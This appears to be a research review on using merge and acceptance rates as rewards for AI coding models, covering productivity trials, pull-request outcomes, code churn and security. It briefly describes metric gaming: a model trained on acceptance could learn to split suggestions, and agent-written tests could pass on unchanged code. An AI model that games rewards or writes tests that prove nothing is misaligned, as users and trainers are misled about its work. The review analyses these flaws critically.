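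When users merge almost everything, the merge rate may not reveal a better model. *Higher-Scoring Coding Models Did Not Get More Work Done* (Hua, 2026) sampled 2,019 pull requests that developers had made with Claude Code. The developers merged 95% themselves, and 90% had no approval from any other account. Hua also used a natural experiment from June 2026, when a US export control directive suspended access to Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 for 19 days. Most of its users moved to Opus 4.8, which scores about 11 percentage points lower on the coding benchmark SWE-Bench Pro.

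Hua compared 297 Fable 5 users with developers who used Opus 4.8 throughout. Access to Fable 5 raised the merge rate by an estimated 1.4 percentage points (95% confidence interval −1.4 to +4.3). Across five ordinary model upgrades, the change was −0.9 points (−1.9 to +0.2). Hua's preferred explanation for these small changes is that developers mostly give agents tasks the older model could already do. Whether or not that is right, a reward based on these merges would barely distinguish the two models.

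Merge rates also depend on the project. Qi and colleagues found that performance fixes were merged 33% of the time in projects that had merged few of the agents' other pull requests, and 84% of the time in those that had merged most. A trainer could account for this by scoring a merge as 1 and a rejection as 0, then subtracting the project's usual merge rate. A merge would then count for 0.67 in the strictest projects and 0.16 in the most lenient.

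### Why people close pull requests

A closed pull request is a poor negative label. Ehsani and colleagues read a random sample of 600 closed pull requests and classified 38% as abandoned, with no meaningful human involvement. Another 23% duplicated other work, and 17% failed automated builds or tests. The researchers classified only 5% as incorrect or incomplete.

Peralta, Hoshi and colleagues (2026), in *Why Are Agentic Pull Requests Merged or Rejected?*, looked for evidence of why 353 pull requests were rejected. They found a clear failure by the agent in 35.7%, a cause in the project's workflow in 31.2% and no visible reason in 33.1%. A trainer who gave all 353 a negative reward would mislabel nearly half of them, even if half of the unexplained rejections were due to bad work.

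The share of rejected fixes with no stated reason varies greatly between studies. Qi and colleagues found no stated reason for 61% of rejected performance fixes, while *Why Are AI Agent Involved Pull Requests (Fix-Related) Remain Unmerged?* (2026) counted only 4% of 326 bug fixes as closed without explanation. Some of that gap must come from differences in how readily the researchers inferred a reason from the surrounding evidence.

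Sometimes a pull request is closed without a person deciding to reject it. Devin closes its own pull requests after seven days without activity, and *Why Agentic-PRs Get Rejected* (2026) attributes 32.1% of Devin's rejections to inactivity. In *Understanding the Rejection of Fixes Generated by Agentic Pull Requests* (2026), 23 rejections were due to problems on the provider's side, such as Copilot reaching a limit on requests. Training on these closures would penalise a model for a maintainer's absence or a provider's technical problems, regardless of the quality of its code.

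Merges can hide faults in the same way. Peralta and colleagues found that 15.4% of 364 merged pull requests had needed a reviewer's help. In half of those cases the agent revised its work after feedback, and in the other half reviewers changed the code themselves. A reward for merging would give the agent full credit in both cases.

### Passing tests and being worth merging

Tests avoid most of these problems because their results don't depend on who asked for the change. They are also fast enough to run on millions of simulated tasks. But maintainers want more from a change than passing tests.

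METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, measured the difference using SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 real issues from open-source projects, with automated tests for grading each solution. Four maintainers from three of the projects reviewed 296 patches by five models released in 2024 and 2025. All but 31 of these patches had passed the tests. The maintainers also reviewed 47 human-written patches that the projects had merged. They were not told which patches came from AI.

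The maintainers accepted only 68% of the human patches. METR treated this as the ceiling and divided the models' results by it, so a model with 34% of its patches accepted would score 50%. On this scale, the maintainers' acceptance rate was on average 24 percentage points below the test pass rate, and METR concludes that maintainers would not merge roughly half of the patches that passed. Some rejected patches had poor style or ignored the project's conventions, while others broke other code or didn't fix the issue.

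The size of the gap is uncertain because the 68% ceiling comes from only 47 patches. The true ceiling could plausibly be anywhere from 55% to 81%, which would put the hypothetical model's score between 62% and 42%. The models also had only one attempt each and no chance to respond to comments. METR thinks better prompting could fix many of the faults, and newer models may do better. Maintainers turned down about a third of the changes that their own projects had once merged, so a single merge decision is a noisy training reward even when a careful expert makes it.

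Tests can also be too strict. OpenAI points out that the tests in a pull request check one particular change, so they may reject other valid solutions. METR found this for only one of the 27 issues it checked, but those issues came from a benchmark that people had already screened for unfair tests.

An agent's own tests are weaker evidence. Qi and colleagues reran 30 merged performance fixes that included changes to tests. Eighteen delivered the claimed improvement, three fell short of it, and nine had no significant benefit or made the code slower. The tests could run on the old code in 28 cases, and in 17 of those they passed, so they could not have shown that the fix worked. One test required a function to finish within 100 milliseconds, but the old version took only about 0.04 milliseconds, so the test would have failed only if the code had become more than 2,000 times slower.

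### Reverts and later fixes

A revert is stronger evidence of a problem in the code than a closure is, but reverts are rare. Hua looked for later pull requests that had "revert" in the title and referred to the original. In the comparison of model upgrades, which covered more than 15,000 pull requests, Hua found 18 reverts within 30 days, 16 from before the upgrades and two from after. Hua considers these too few to analyse, and several may have come from one project, so they may not be independent evidence of an improvement. The search also misses reverts made without a pull request.

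Counting labels in AIDev doesn't measure how often agents' code is reverted. *A Task-Level Evaluation of AI Agents in Open-Source Projects* (2026) lists 16 pull requests of the type "revert", but agents wrote those reverts, and the code they undid may not have come from an agent.

Developers more often repair a fault than undo the whole change. Takerngsaksiri, Duong and Barnett (2026), in *Who Finishes the Job?*, followed 4,505 merged agent pull requests and confirmed a later fix for 4.5% of them within 30 days. They first looked for later fixes to the same files, which gave candidates for 22.9% of the pull requests, and then people and a language model checked whether each candidate repaired the original change. A trainer who skipped that check would penalise about five times as many pull requests, mostly for unrelated work on frequently edited files. About half of the fixes arrived in the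 first week, so waiting a month instead of a week roughly doubles the number of faults a trainer can learn from but delays the data by more than three weeks.

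## Whether acceptance tracks productivity

Whether a high acceptance rate means that an assistant makes its users more productive can depend on how productivity is measured. A company can ask developers whether they feel more productive, count the code they produce, time their tasks, or find out whether anyone uses the resulting software. The same tool can do well on one of these measures and badly on another.

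### The survey behind the metric

The best-known evidence that acceptance rate tracks productivity is a survey that GitHub ran in early 2022, reported in *Productivity Assessment of Neural Code Completion* (Ziegler, Kalliamvakou and colleagues, 2022). The researchers emailed 17,420 people who were using a free preview of Copilot, and matched 2,047 responses to four weeks of usage logs. Respondents rated 12 statements, such as "I complete tasks faster when using GitHub Copilot", from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree), and each respondent's average rating was their productivity score.

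Respondents accepted 27% of the suggestions they saw. On average, 64% of a developer's accepted suggestions were unchanged after 30 seconds and 46% after ten minutes. The table shows how closely some logged measures tracked the productivity score.

| Measure | Correlation with productivity score |
|---|---|
| Acceptance rate | 0.24 |
| Suggestions accepted and unchanged after 30 seconds, as a share of those shown | 0.21 |
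| Accepted characters per hour | 0.16 |
| Share of accepted suggestions unchanged after 30 seconds | 0.06 |
| Share of accepted suggestions unchanged after ten minutes | 0.00 |

Acceptance rate had the strongest correlation with reported productivity, but at 0.24 the correlation is weak. It accounts for about 6% of the variation in productivity scores (0.24² = 0.058) among the 1,780 respondents with data on both. If both measures follow a bell curve, the person with the higher acceptance rate in a random pair of respondents reports higher productivity about 58% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

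Ziegler and colleagues were surprised that persistence did worse. They reason that a rough suggestion a developer can work from may be more useful than a correct but obvious line that saves only a few keystrokes.

Another likely reason is that acceptance and the survey answers both reflect the developer's impression of Copilot. Someone who likes it will probably accept more suggestions and also rate it higher, whether or not it saves her time. Persistence depends more on what happens to the code afterwards, so it reflects her first impression less. The survey is therefore evidence that acceptance tracks perceived productivity, but only weak evidence that it tracks speed. Ziegler and colleagues make a similar distinction, and cite an earlier experiment in which developers liked Copilot but finished their tasks no faster.

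### Acceptance and time per task

Mozannar, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *The RealHumanEval*, compared acceptance with speed. They gave 243 people, mostly computer science students, 35 minutes to complete as many short programming tasks as they could. Some worked without AI, some had inline completion and some had a chat assistant. The models were Meta's CodeLlama in two sizes (7 and 34 billion weights), OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and, for chat only, GPT-4o. They assigned participants at random, except for the GPT-4o group, which joined later.

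People without AI averaged 400 seconds per task. The time column below combines completion and chat, while the other two columns cover completion only.

| Model | Change in time per task | Suggestions accepted | Helpfulness rating out of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | −78 s | 15% | 5.1 |
| CodeLlama 34B | −64 s | 5% | 3.3 |
| CodeLlama 7B | +10 s | 9% | 4.2 |

Users accepted a larger share of suggestions from the smaller CodeLlama than from the larger one, although people using the smaller model were slightly slower than people with no AI. The models' helpfulness ratings were in the same order as their acceptance rates. Users of the larger model often complained that its completions ignored the surrounding code, and some completions were in the wrong programming language.

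This reversal is less certain than it appears in the table. Neither the difference between 5% and 9% (p = 0.19) nor the 64-second saving (p = 0.12) is statistically significant. The chat results are a better test because both measures come from the same interface. People chatting with the larger CodeLlama finished tasks 22.8% faster than those chatting with the smaller one (95% confidence interval 2.8% to 38.7%), but they didn't copy code more often. They copied from 27% of the larger model's messages, compared with 29% of the smaller model's.

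Persistence tracked productivity better in Mozannar and colleagues' study than in GitHub's survey. Accepted suggestions from GPT-3.5 and the larger CodeLlama were more likely to still be in the code after 15, 30 and 60 seconds than those from the smaller CodeLlama. The two results don't conflict, because GitHub compared persistence with users' opinions of their productivity, while Mozannar and colleagues compared it with the time users took. But with only three models, even a measure unrelated to speed would have a one-in-three chance of ranking the model whose users were slowest last.

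Acceptance may not reflect a change in speed, partly because developers also spend time checking suggestions. *Reading Between the Lines* (2022) classifies what programmers do while they work with Copilot, using recorded sessions that the programmers labelled themselves. In one category, deferring thought, a programmer puts off checking a suggestion. The delay before she presses Tab then leaves out much of the checking time, so the paper proposes a formula to correct for it.

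Suppose a developer accepts a suggested function after two seconds, then spends 40 seconds checking it, and would have needed 60 seconds to write it herself. She saves 18 seconds if the function is right and loses 42 if it is wrong and she has to write it anyway. Such suggestions save her time on average only if more than 70% are right (42 / 60), but the log records the same two-second acceptance whether the function is right or wrong.

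### METR's trials with experienced developers

Some of the largest reported gains in speed come from small, self-contained tasks. In *The Impact of AI on Developer Productivity* (2023), programmers had to write a web server in JavaScript as quickly as possible, and those with Copilot were 56% faster. In *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (2025), Becker, Rush and colleagues cite that figure but consider the task unrepresentative, partly because models had probably seen a lot of similar code in training.

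Becker and colleagues at METR ran a trial on real work between February and June 2025. Sixteen developers completed 246 tasks in open-source projects they had contributed to for an average of five years. For almost all the tasks, a simulated coin toss decided whether the developer could use AI. When AI was allowed, developers mostly used Cursor with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

Tasks took 19% longer with AI (95% confidence interval 2% to 39%). The developers had expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and after the trial they still believed it had cut it by 20%. They would probably have reported a productivity gain on GitHub's questionnaire.

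Cursor's data, available for 13 of the developers, shows they accepted less than 44% of what the AI generated. Accepted code also needed work, as every developer reported having to modify AI code and 56% said they often had to make major changes. Reviewing and cleaning up AI output took about 9% of their time, and waiting for it took another 4%. One developer spent at least an hour trying to solve a problem with AI before he discarded all the changes and did it himself. An acceptance rate can count that attempt the same as a suggestion dismissed in a second, because it doesn't measure the time spent.

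Counting lines of code would also have been misleading. With AI, developers wrote 47% more lines for each hour they had expected the work to take. The work took 19% longer with AI, so they wrote roughly 24% more lines per hour actually worked (1.47 / 1.19). Some of the extra code may have been useful, but a manager who looked only at lines per hour would have seen a large gain even though the work took longer.

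The developers in the study knew their projects extremely well, and the projects averaged over a million lines of code, so the slowdown doesn't apply to developers in general. Becker and colleagues found some evidence that AI slowed these developers down most on the kinds of task they knew best.

The tools have also improved since then. METR (2026) began a second trial in August 2025, when many developers were already using coding agents such as Claude Code and Codex. It collected data on more than 800 tasks from ten of the original developers and 47 new ones.

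| Group | Change in time with AI | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Original trial, early 2025 | +19% | +2% to +39% |
| Returning developers, from August 2025 | −18% | −38% to +9% |
| New developers, from August 2025 | −4% | −15% to +9% |

METR considers the new estimates unreliable and probably too pessimistic. More developers refused to take part because they didn't want to do half their work without AI, and between 30% and 50% of those who took part said they had held back some tasks for the same reason. For example, AI might save a developer 5% of the time on seven of ten equally long tasks and 60% on the other three. Her true saving would be 21.5%, but if she kept those three out of the trial, METR would measure 5%.

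METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably put off more people. One developer completed none of the tasks that had to be done without AI. Others struggled to say how long a task had taken because they worked on something else while an agent was running. METR thinks AI probably sped developers up more in early 2026 than a year earlier, but calls its data "only very weak evidence" of how much.

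### More pull requests

Field experiments that count output have found gains more consistently. Cui and colleagues ran three with professional developers who used Copilot's inline completion, and measured output mainly in pull requests. Becker and colleagues, citing a June 2025 version of the Cui paper, give the overall result as 26% more output. They also point out that developers can raise such a count by splitting the same work into smaller pieces.

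Splitting is a particular risk when the count is also a target. In June 2025, the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software company asked its engineers to use AI to double the number of merged pull requests per engineer within a year. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied what happened, using data on 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026. The developers used Cursor at first and then mostly Claude Code.

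Pull requests per active developer rose 109%, from 21.2 a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026, but that rise also reflects everything else that changed at the company. He and colleagues compared each developer's output with their own earlier output and with that of coworkers in the same month, and estimated that AI use raised output by 46%. Two other methods, which compare developers who had started using AI only with those who hadn't started yet, gave average increases of about 14% and 18%, neither statistically significant at the 5% level. He and colleagues argue that these two methods understate an effect that grows with use.

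Developers who had accumulated more AI-written code opened more pull requests. This correlation is hard to interpret because a developer who gets more done for any reason will also accumulate more AI-written code.

The developers don't seem to have reached the target by splitting their work into smaller pull requests. The median pull request grew from 35 changed lines to 61, and the numbers of new features and bug fixes both more than doubled. Extra working days explain at most a fifth of the gain. The growth in pull request size is weaker evidence than it looks, though, because AI tools can write more lines for the same job, as they may have done in METR's first trial. He and colleagues acknowledge that none of their checks measures what the added code accomplishes.

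The value of the gain is also unclear. Between July 2025 and April 2026, monthly spending on Claude Code rose about twentyfold, from $42 to $856 per developer, while pull requests per developer rose about 1.7 times, so spending per pull request rose about twelvefold. Pull requests per reviewer doubled, and the share of pull requests reviewed by a person fell from 89% to 68%. A merge at this company was therefore weaker evidence of a colleague's approval at the end of the study than at the start.

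The gain also depended on the age of the project. Starting to use AI raised a developer's output by 44% in projects created since 2022 and by 12% in older ones, though the 12% gain isn't statistically significant. This fits METR's first trial, where the projects were about ten years old on average.

### From code to software that people use

Merged code is not yet a finished product. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) follows more than 100,000 developers on GitHub from 2022 to 2026, through three successive generations of tools: Copilot's inline completion; agents that work alongside the developer, such as Claude Code; and agents that carry out a task on their own, such as Codex when it runs remotely. The table gives the estimated effect of adopting all three. A commit is a saved set of changes, and a release is a packaged version of the software.

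| Outcome | Level after adoption, compared with no AI |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 times |
| Files changed | 3.9 times |
| Commits | 2.8 times |
| Pull requests | 2.5 times |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 times |
| Releases | 1.3 times |

Coding activity, measured in commits, rose by 180%, while releases rose by 30%. Inline completion alone showed the same pattern, raising lines of code by 228%, commits by 36% and releases by 10%. Accepted characters, which include text the developer later deletes, are an even less direct measure of releases than lines of code. An accurate count of accepted code can therefore greatly exaggerate the increase in finished software.

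Demirer and colleagues explain the pattern by bottlenecks. Someone still has to review the code, combine it with other people's and decide that it is ready. In their model, each stage combines the output X of the previous stage with human effort H, and the two are poor substitutes for each other. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25, where 0 would mean that extra code is useless without extra human effort. If X and H have equal weight and both start at 1, the output of a stage is:

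Y = (½X⁻³ + ½H⁻³)^(−1/3)

The exponent −3 comes from the elasticity: (0.25 − 1) / 0.25 = −3. With human effort fixed at 1, doubling the code raises Y by 21%. Ten times as much code raises it by 26%, and no amount of extra code can raise it further. The equal weights are only illustrative, but any fixed weights give a ceiling.

The estimates come from a matched comparison, not a randomised experiment. Demirer and colleagues matched each adopter with a similarly active developer in the same week of the previous year, because many people who seem not to use AI use it privately. The matched developers had been following similar trends, which supports the comparison. But someone may adopt a tool just as she starts a large project, which would then account for part of the increase in her activity. Releases are also an imperfect measure, because a company that updates its website every day may never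 publish a release on GitHub.

Demirer and colleagues therefore also looked for signs of use in the Apple App Store, Google Play, the Chrome Web Store and SourceForge. Most had more new apps after mid-2025, but total use of new apps in their first three months didn't rise in any of the four. The extra apps may be poor, or people may not have found them yet. These data leave out software that companies write for their own use, which could account for much of the benefit.

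### Where acceptance rate is still useful

The best-supported use of acceptance rate is coarse monitoring of a single product. If Copilot's rate fell from 27% to 20% overnight, GitHub would have good reason to look for a fault, such as slow responses or a bad model update. The comparison has to be between similar users at similar times. In GitHub's 2022 data, American users accepted 21.2% of suggestions during working hours and 23.5% at weekends. Most of that difference arose because different people were coding, and those who rarely worked at weekends accepted less than usual when they did.

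Ziegler and colleagues also recommend using acceptance rate to compare small changes to a model, but not to evaluate changes in how the product operates. The JetBrains filter changed how the product operates, since it raised acceptance by hiding suggestions.

Comparing different tools by acceptance rate is much harder to justify. The reported rate for IntelliCode Compose, an earlier completion system, was 10%, compared with 27% for Copilot. Ziegler and colleagues attribute the gap to differences in the kinds of completion or the interface. But even when three models shared one interface, in the experiment by Mozannar and colleagues, ranking them by acceptance rate gave a different order from ranking them by how fast their users worked.

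Acceptance is least reliable as a training target. Ziegler and colleagues warn that a tool could raise its acceptance rate by cutting suggestions in half. Suppose it shows 100 suggestions and users accept 30. If it instead shows the first half of each, and offers the second half only when the first is accepted, users will see about 130 suggestions and accept about 60. The rate rises from 30% to 46%, but the code in the file is the same. A person reading the figures can notice this change and allow for it, but a model trained on acceptance alone would learn to split its suggestions.

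There is also a statistical reason not to train on acceptance alone. The correlation of 0.24 comes from comparing different people who used the same version of Copilot. It doesn't show that raising one person's acceptance rate would make her more productive, or even make her feel more productive.

A company might still train for perceived usefulness, because customers pay for tools they like. Many of the developers in METR's first trial kept using Cursor after it had slowed them down. Some found that working with AI took less effort, which is a benefit even if the work takes longer.

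The alternatives are also expensive. METR's first trial used 246 tasks of about two hours each and measured the effect of AI to within about 18 percentage points either way. Measuring it to within two points would take about 21,000 tasks, if the tasks were independent. At METR's original rate of $150 an hour, the developers' pay alone would cost more than $6 million. A company that tests dozens of models a month can't do this for each one, but it could occasionally run a smaller timed experiment to check whether a rising acceptance rate still goes with faster work.

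## Quality, security and churn of accepted code

If a developer finishes a task sooner but a colleague has to repair the accepted code a month later, some of the time saved is lost. Timed experiments and counts of pull requests don't include that later repair. To measure it, researchers have to identify which code an AI wrote and then follow that code through the project's later history.

### Identifying AI-written code

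Version control records who made each change and when, but not whether that person typed it. Researchers use four kinds of evidence instead.

| Evidence | What it identifies | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Tool logs | Text that the user accepted | They lose track of text that she later moves or rewrites, and miss code pasted from other tools |
| Commit trailers and bot accounts | Changes that name an AI tool as author or co-author | They miss unlabelled AI code, and include a person's lines in the same commit |
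| Classifiers | Code that resembles a model's style | They flag some human code and miss some AI code |
| Adoption dates | Projects before and after someone sets up a tool | They don't show which lines the tool wrote or whether people kept using it |

A trailer, which is a line at the end of a commit message such as "Co-authored-by: Claude", can attribute code to an agent even when a person wrote some of it, and so can a label on a whole pull request. *Will It Survive?* (Rahman, Begoug and Shihab, 2026) checked 325 merged pull requests that the AIDev dataset attributes to agents. The agent had made all the substantive changes in 67% of them, an agent and a person had shared the work in 22%, and a person had done all of it in 6%. The rest were unclear. *Do These Violent Delights Have Violent Ends?* (Xia and Miller, 2026) points out that the "human" code used for comparison may also include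 inline AI suggestions that left no trace, which would make AI and human code look more alike than they are.

Classifiers that detect AI-written code are less reliable when such code is rare. If 100 of 1,000 lines are AI-written, a classifier that catches 90% of them and wrongly flags 5% of the human-written lines will flag 90 AI lines and 45 human ones. A third of the flagged lines would then be human-written.

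### What the measures count

- Churn: in GitClear's definition, the share of lines that developers revert or update less than two weeks after writing them.
- Duplication: the share of lines in copied blocks. The analysis program SonarQube usually counts a block if at least 10 consecutive statements or 100 tokens are the same.
- Complexity: a score for how hard code is to understand, which rises with branches, loops and nesting.
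- Static-analysis warnings: possible bugs, security flaws and maintenance problems that a program finds by reading code without running it. Some are false alarms.
- Survival: the share of lines still unchanged after a given time. Studies often compare two groups with a hazard ratio. A ratio of 1.2 means that, among lines that have lasted so far, those in the first group change at a 20% higher rate.

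Churn can rise because someone improved the code. Suppose an agent adds 100 lines that export reports in three formats, including three copies of the same 20-line check. A week later, a developer puts the check into one shared function and replaces each copy with a one-line call. This removes or moves 60 of the agent's 100 lines, so churn is 60%, or 40% if the measuring tool counts one copy as moved rather than deleted. Churn would have been zero if she had left the copies alone. The code now does the same job in 63 lines, and a future correction to the check needs one edit instead of three.

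The 60% is partly right as feedback on the agent's draft, because the agent should have written one function in the first place. But the project is improving, so a manager would be wrong to read the 60% as a sign of deterioration.

### Projects that adopted Cursor

*Speed at the Cost of Quality* (He, Miller and colleagues, 2025) provides the best evidence on cause and effect. The study matched 806 open-source projects that had a Cursor configuration file with 1,380 that had no such file but had the same main language and similar past activity. It treated the date the file first appeared as the adoption date. It then used difference-in-differences, which compares how much the two groups changed over the same months. If warnings rose by 50% in adopting projects and by 15% in the others, the estimated effect of adoption would be an increase of about 30% (1.50 / 1.15).

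| Outcome | Estimated effect of adopting Cursor |
|---|---|
| Commits per month | +2.6% (not significant) |
| Lines added per month | +28.6% |
| Static-analysis warnings | +30.3% |
| Complexity | +41.6% |
| Duplication | +7.0% (not significant) |

Projects added far more code in the first two months, but the gain then disappeared. Warnings and complexity stayed high. Both are totals for the whole project, so they tend to rise as the project grows. He and colleagues therefore fitted a second model of how project size, output and quality affect each other over time. In that model, Cursor had no detectable effect of its own on warnings, but complexity was still about 9% higher. Most of the extra warnings probably came from writing more code rather than worse code.

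A configuration file shows only that someone set up Cursor, and many of the comparison projects may have used Copilot or ChatGPT. The effects on quality were larger in projects where the people who edited the Cursor files also made at least 80% of the commits, as one would expect if Cursor caused these effects. All the Cursor projects adopted it between January 2024 and March 2025, so the estimates may not apply to current agents.

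### GitClear's trend lines

Many claims that AI is making code worse go back to GitClear, a company that sells code analytics. It reported rising churn in about 153 million changed lines from 2020 to 2023. GitClear's *AI Copilot Code Quality* (2025) extends the data through 2024, to 211 million lines, and reports a fourfold rise in code cloning. Bowley, in *Gitclear’s latest report indicates GenAI is having a negative impact*, adds that moved lines fell by 44% in 2024, to less than a tenth of changes. Developers move code when they turn copies into a shared function, so fewer moves and more copies suggest less refactoring.

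These figures compare one year with another and have no control group. According to LeadDev's *Three Themes of AI Code Sabotage* (2025), GitClear took its yearly AI adoption rates from developer surveys. The trends could therefore reflect AI or anything else that changed in those years, such as who was writing code and for what kind of project. In the study with matched controls, the increase in duplication was small enough to be due to chance. Both results may be right, because GitClear counts copying in new changes, while SonarQube measures the duplicated share of the whole project, which changes slowly.

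GitClear has since compared developers who use AI heavily with those who don't. This is a better design, but Harding (2026) acknowledges in *Developer Cohort Analysis AI Coding Output* that heavy users are more often senior engineers or members of startup teams. LeadDev reports a further study of 623 million changes from 2023 to 2026, in which developers reused much less code than before AI. Harding, GitClear's chief executive, told LeadDev that duplication had not risen as much and that churn had risen only somewhat.

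### How long agents' code lasts

Rahman and colleagues tested whether agents' code is disposable by checking whether developers change it sooner than human code in the same project. They studied 648,959 lines from 2,794 merged pull requests in 215 open-source projects. When they gave every pull request equal weight, agents' lines changed at a 17% lower rate than human lines (hazard ratio 0.83, 95% confidence interval 0.75 to 0.93). When they gave every line equal weight, there was no significant difference.

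*Revisiting the Survival of Agent-Attributed Code* (Rahman, Begoug and Shihab, 2026) then reported 88 analyses of code from the same projects, 44 for Devin and 44 for four agents that developers supervise more closely, mainly Copilot. After accounting for the tendency of lines in the same project to change together, it found that the supervised agents' code lasted longer than human code in 24 of the 44 analyses and less long in one. For Devin, 40 of the 44 analyses showed no difference.

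A researcher could in good faith weight Devin's code by line, by pull request or by block of added lines, but the choice greatly changes the result. In comparisons across projects, Devin's hazard ratio was 0.90 when every line counted equally, 1.19 when every pull request did, and 1.56 when every block of added lines did. A single pull request contained 42% of all Devin's lines, and less than 5% of those lines changed.

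Code written by AI agents can last as long as human code and still contain more bugs. In 182 projects that Xia and Miller followed from May 2025 to May 2026, agents' lines were changed at about the same overall rate as human lines (hazard ratio 1.11, interval 0.85 to 1.45). But agents' lines had corrective changes, mostly bug fixes, at a 49% higher rate (interval 5% to 112%). After 180 days, bug fixes had changed 4.0% of agents' lines and 2.7% of human lines.

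This finding depends on which changes are counted as corrections. When Rahman and colleagues applied a similar design to their own data, the hazard ratio for corrective changes was 0.68 with labels based mainly on keywords in commit messages and 1.37 with labels from language models. Neither was statistically significant.

Takerngsaksiri and colleagues relied less on such labels, because they checked each candidate fix against the original change. Within 30 days, 3.7% of agents' merged pull requests and 2.3% of human ones needed a confirmed fix. Within the same projects, the odds of needing a fix were 1.62 times as high for agents' pull requests (interval 1.10 to 2.39). Together, the studies suggest that agents' code needs somewhat more bug fixes than human code, although it isn't rewritten sooner. The size of the difference is uncertain, because both intervals come close to including no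 difference.

A larger study, *Debt Behind the AI Boom* (Liu, Widyasari and colleagues, 2026), looked for faults directly by running analysis tools on the code before and after 302,579 commits labelled as AI-written. The share of commits that introduced at least one problem ranged from 7.5% for GitHub Copilot to 14.8% for Gemini. Most of the problems were code smells, such as unused variables, which make code harder to maintain without breaking it. The commits removed slightly more smells than they added, but added about 1.5 times as many security problems as they removed. The study didn't compare these commits with human-written ones, so these rates don't show that AI writes worse code than people do.

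### Vulnerabilities in tests and in merged code

In 2021, Pearce and colleagues found vulnerabilities in about 40% of the code that Copilot wrote for security-sensitive tasks. In a 2022 experiment by Perry and colleagues, people with an AI assistant wrote less secure code than those without one. The results of such experiments are mixed, according to He and colleagues.

Newer models still fail many tests of this kind. Veracode, which sells application security products, gives models 80 coding tasks that each have a secure and an insecure solution. Security Today's *AI-Generated Code Poses Major Security Risks* (2025) reports that more than 100 models produced the insecure solution 45% of the time. Veracode's *2026 GenAI Code Security Report* (2026) adds 11 new models. The best, GPT-5.5, passed 68% of the tests, and six others passed between 50% and 53%. Models do especially badly at preventing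 cross-site scripting, in which an attacker's code runs in another user's browser. Veracode's *Is AI-Generated Code Secure?* (2026) reports a 15% pass rate for cross-site scripting.

*AI writes half our code now* (The Next Web, 2026) reports an average pass rate of 56%, up from 55% when the programme began. If that average includes all the older models, much better new ones would barely change it. The scores of the 11 new models are better evidence that progress has been slow.

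No user had accepted any of this code. The rates look far lower in merged code, where 1.7% of the commits that Liu and colleagues analysed introduced a possible security problem. But the rate could be this low even if developers caught no vulnerabilities before merging, because most commits involve no security decision. If 4% of commits did, and the AI made the wrong choice in 44% of those, 1.8% of all commits would contain a flaw without any checking.

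A comparison with human code in the same projects is more useful. Xia and Miller found that agents' commits introduced 1.14 times as many security warnings per line as human commits, and 1.51 times as many severe ones. The warnings come from an analysis tool, and some will be false alarms. The excess matters, but it is much smaller than a 44% failure rate might suggest.

### How long to wait before scoring an accepted suggestion

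Many faults appear long after the five minutes that Microsoft's tests of inline suggestions cover. In *Will It Survive?*, the lines that someone eventually changed had lasted a median of about 40 days. Liu and colleagues describe a test script for Intel's RealSense cameras in which Copilot replaced a number with a named constant but never defined it. The maintainer fixed the error three weeks later. In another project, Devin used a variable without defining it, and the error stayed for 42 days. Under a reward based on the first five minutes, both pieces of code would count as successes.

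Waiting longer catches more faults but makes the feedback older. Cursor's training cycle for Composer allows a new model version every five hours. The table shows how many newer versions would exist at that rate by the time the reward arrived.

| Wait before scoring | Newer versions by then | Faults the reward can reflect |
|---|---|---|
| Five minutes | 0 | Those the user notices at once |
| One week | About 34 | About half of those that someone fixes within a month |
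| 30 days | 144 | The missing constant |
| 180 days | 864 | Both undefined names |

A reward that arrives after 30 days is no longer on-policy, but the company could still use it to choose examples for supervised fine-tuning or to check whether its releases are improving.

A longer wait also makes it harder to tell why the code changed. In the data from Xia and Miller, about 24% of agents' lines had changed by the end of the study, while bug fixes had changed 4.0% of lines within 180 days. The periods differ, but the figures suggest that only about one in six changes was a bug fix. A persistence reward would also penalise the model for the rest, including new features and refactoring like the shared check.

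Early changes can be misleading too. When Devin changed its own merged code, it typically did so within three days. In 14 of 20 cases that Rahman and colleagues examined, it was continuing the original work. A trainer can have a language model sort the changes by purpose, but the reward then depends on the same kind of labels that reversed the bug-fix result.

Predicting at the time of the merge whether a suggestion will last would avoid the wait to find out. Rahman and colleagues tried this for files that agents had changed. Given one file that later changed again and one that didn't, a predictor based on file size and recent history ranked the first higher 78% of the time, compared with 70% for a predictor based on the code itself. Training a model on the better predictor would mostly teach it to avoid large files that change often.

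A company could instead train on the short window and use the long one as an occasional check on a sample of merged code. Even this needs a lot of data, because confirmed fixes are rare. The company would need about 2,500 merged pull requests from each of two versions to have an 80% chance of distinguishing them if 3.7% of one version's pull requests need fixes and 2.3% of the other's do. It would also have to keep each version in use long enough to collect them, which may be difficult if it replaces the model every five hours.

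## Acceptance without review

Some faults that developers fix weeks after a merge, such as an undefined constant, are visible to anyone who reads the code. Acceptance is good evidence about a suggestion's quality only if the user checked the suggestion, and the log usually doesn't show whether she did.

### Automation bias and reasonable trust

Automation bias is the tendency to accept an automated suggestion without checking it enough. *Michael is better than Mehmet* quotes a definition by Mosier and colleagues that covers two kinds of error. People make commission errors when they follow wrong advice, and omission errors when they miss a problem because the system didn't flag it. A developer who accepts a wrong tax formula from an assistant makes a commission error. She makes an omission error if she misses a security hole because the assistant didn't mention it when reviewing her code.

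Whether a suggestion is worth checking depends on how long the check takes and how much repair time it saves. Suppose 2% of suggestions contain a fault, a 30-second check finds half of the faults, and a missed fault takes ten minutes to fix. Checking a suggestion then saves an average of 6 seconds of repair time (0.02 × 0.5 × 600), so the developer is right to skip it. If a missed fault takes two hours to fix, the average saving is 72 seconds, and the check is worth doing.

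She shows automation bias only if she skips the check in the second case. But both cases are equally bad for a company that trains on her acceptances, because she didn't judge the suggestion in either. Better models may make this worse. *Automation-Induced Complacency Potential* cites research showing that people are more likely to monitor a system too little when it is highly reliable.

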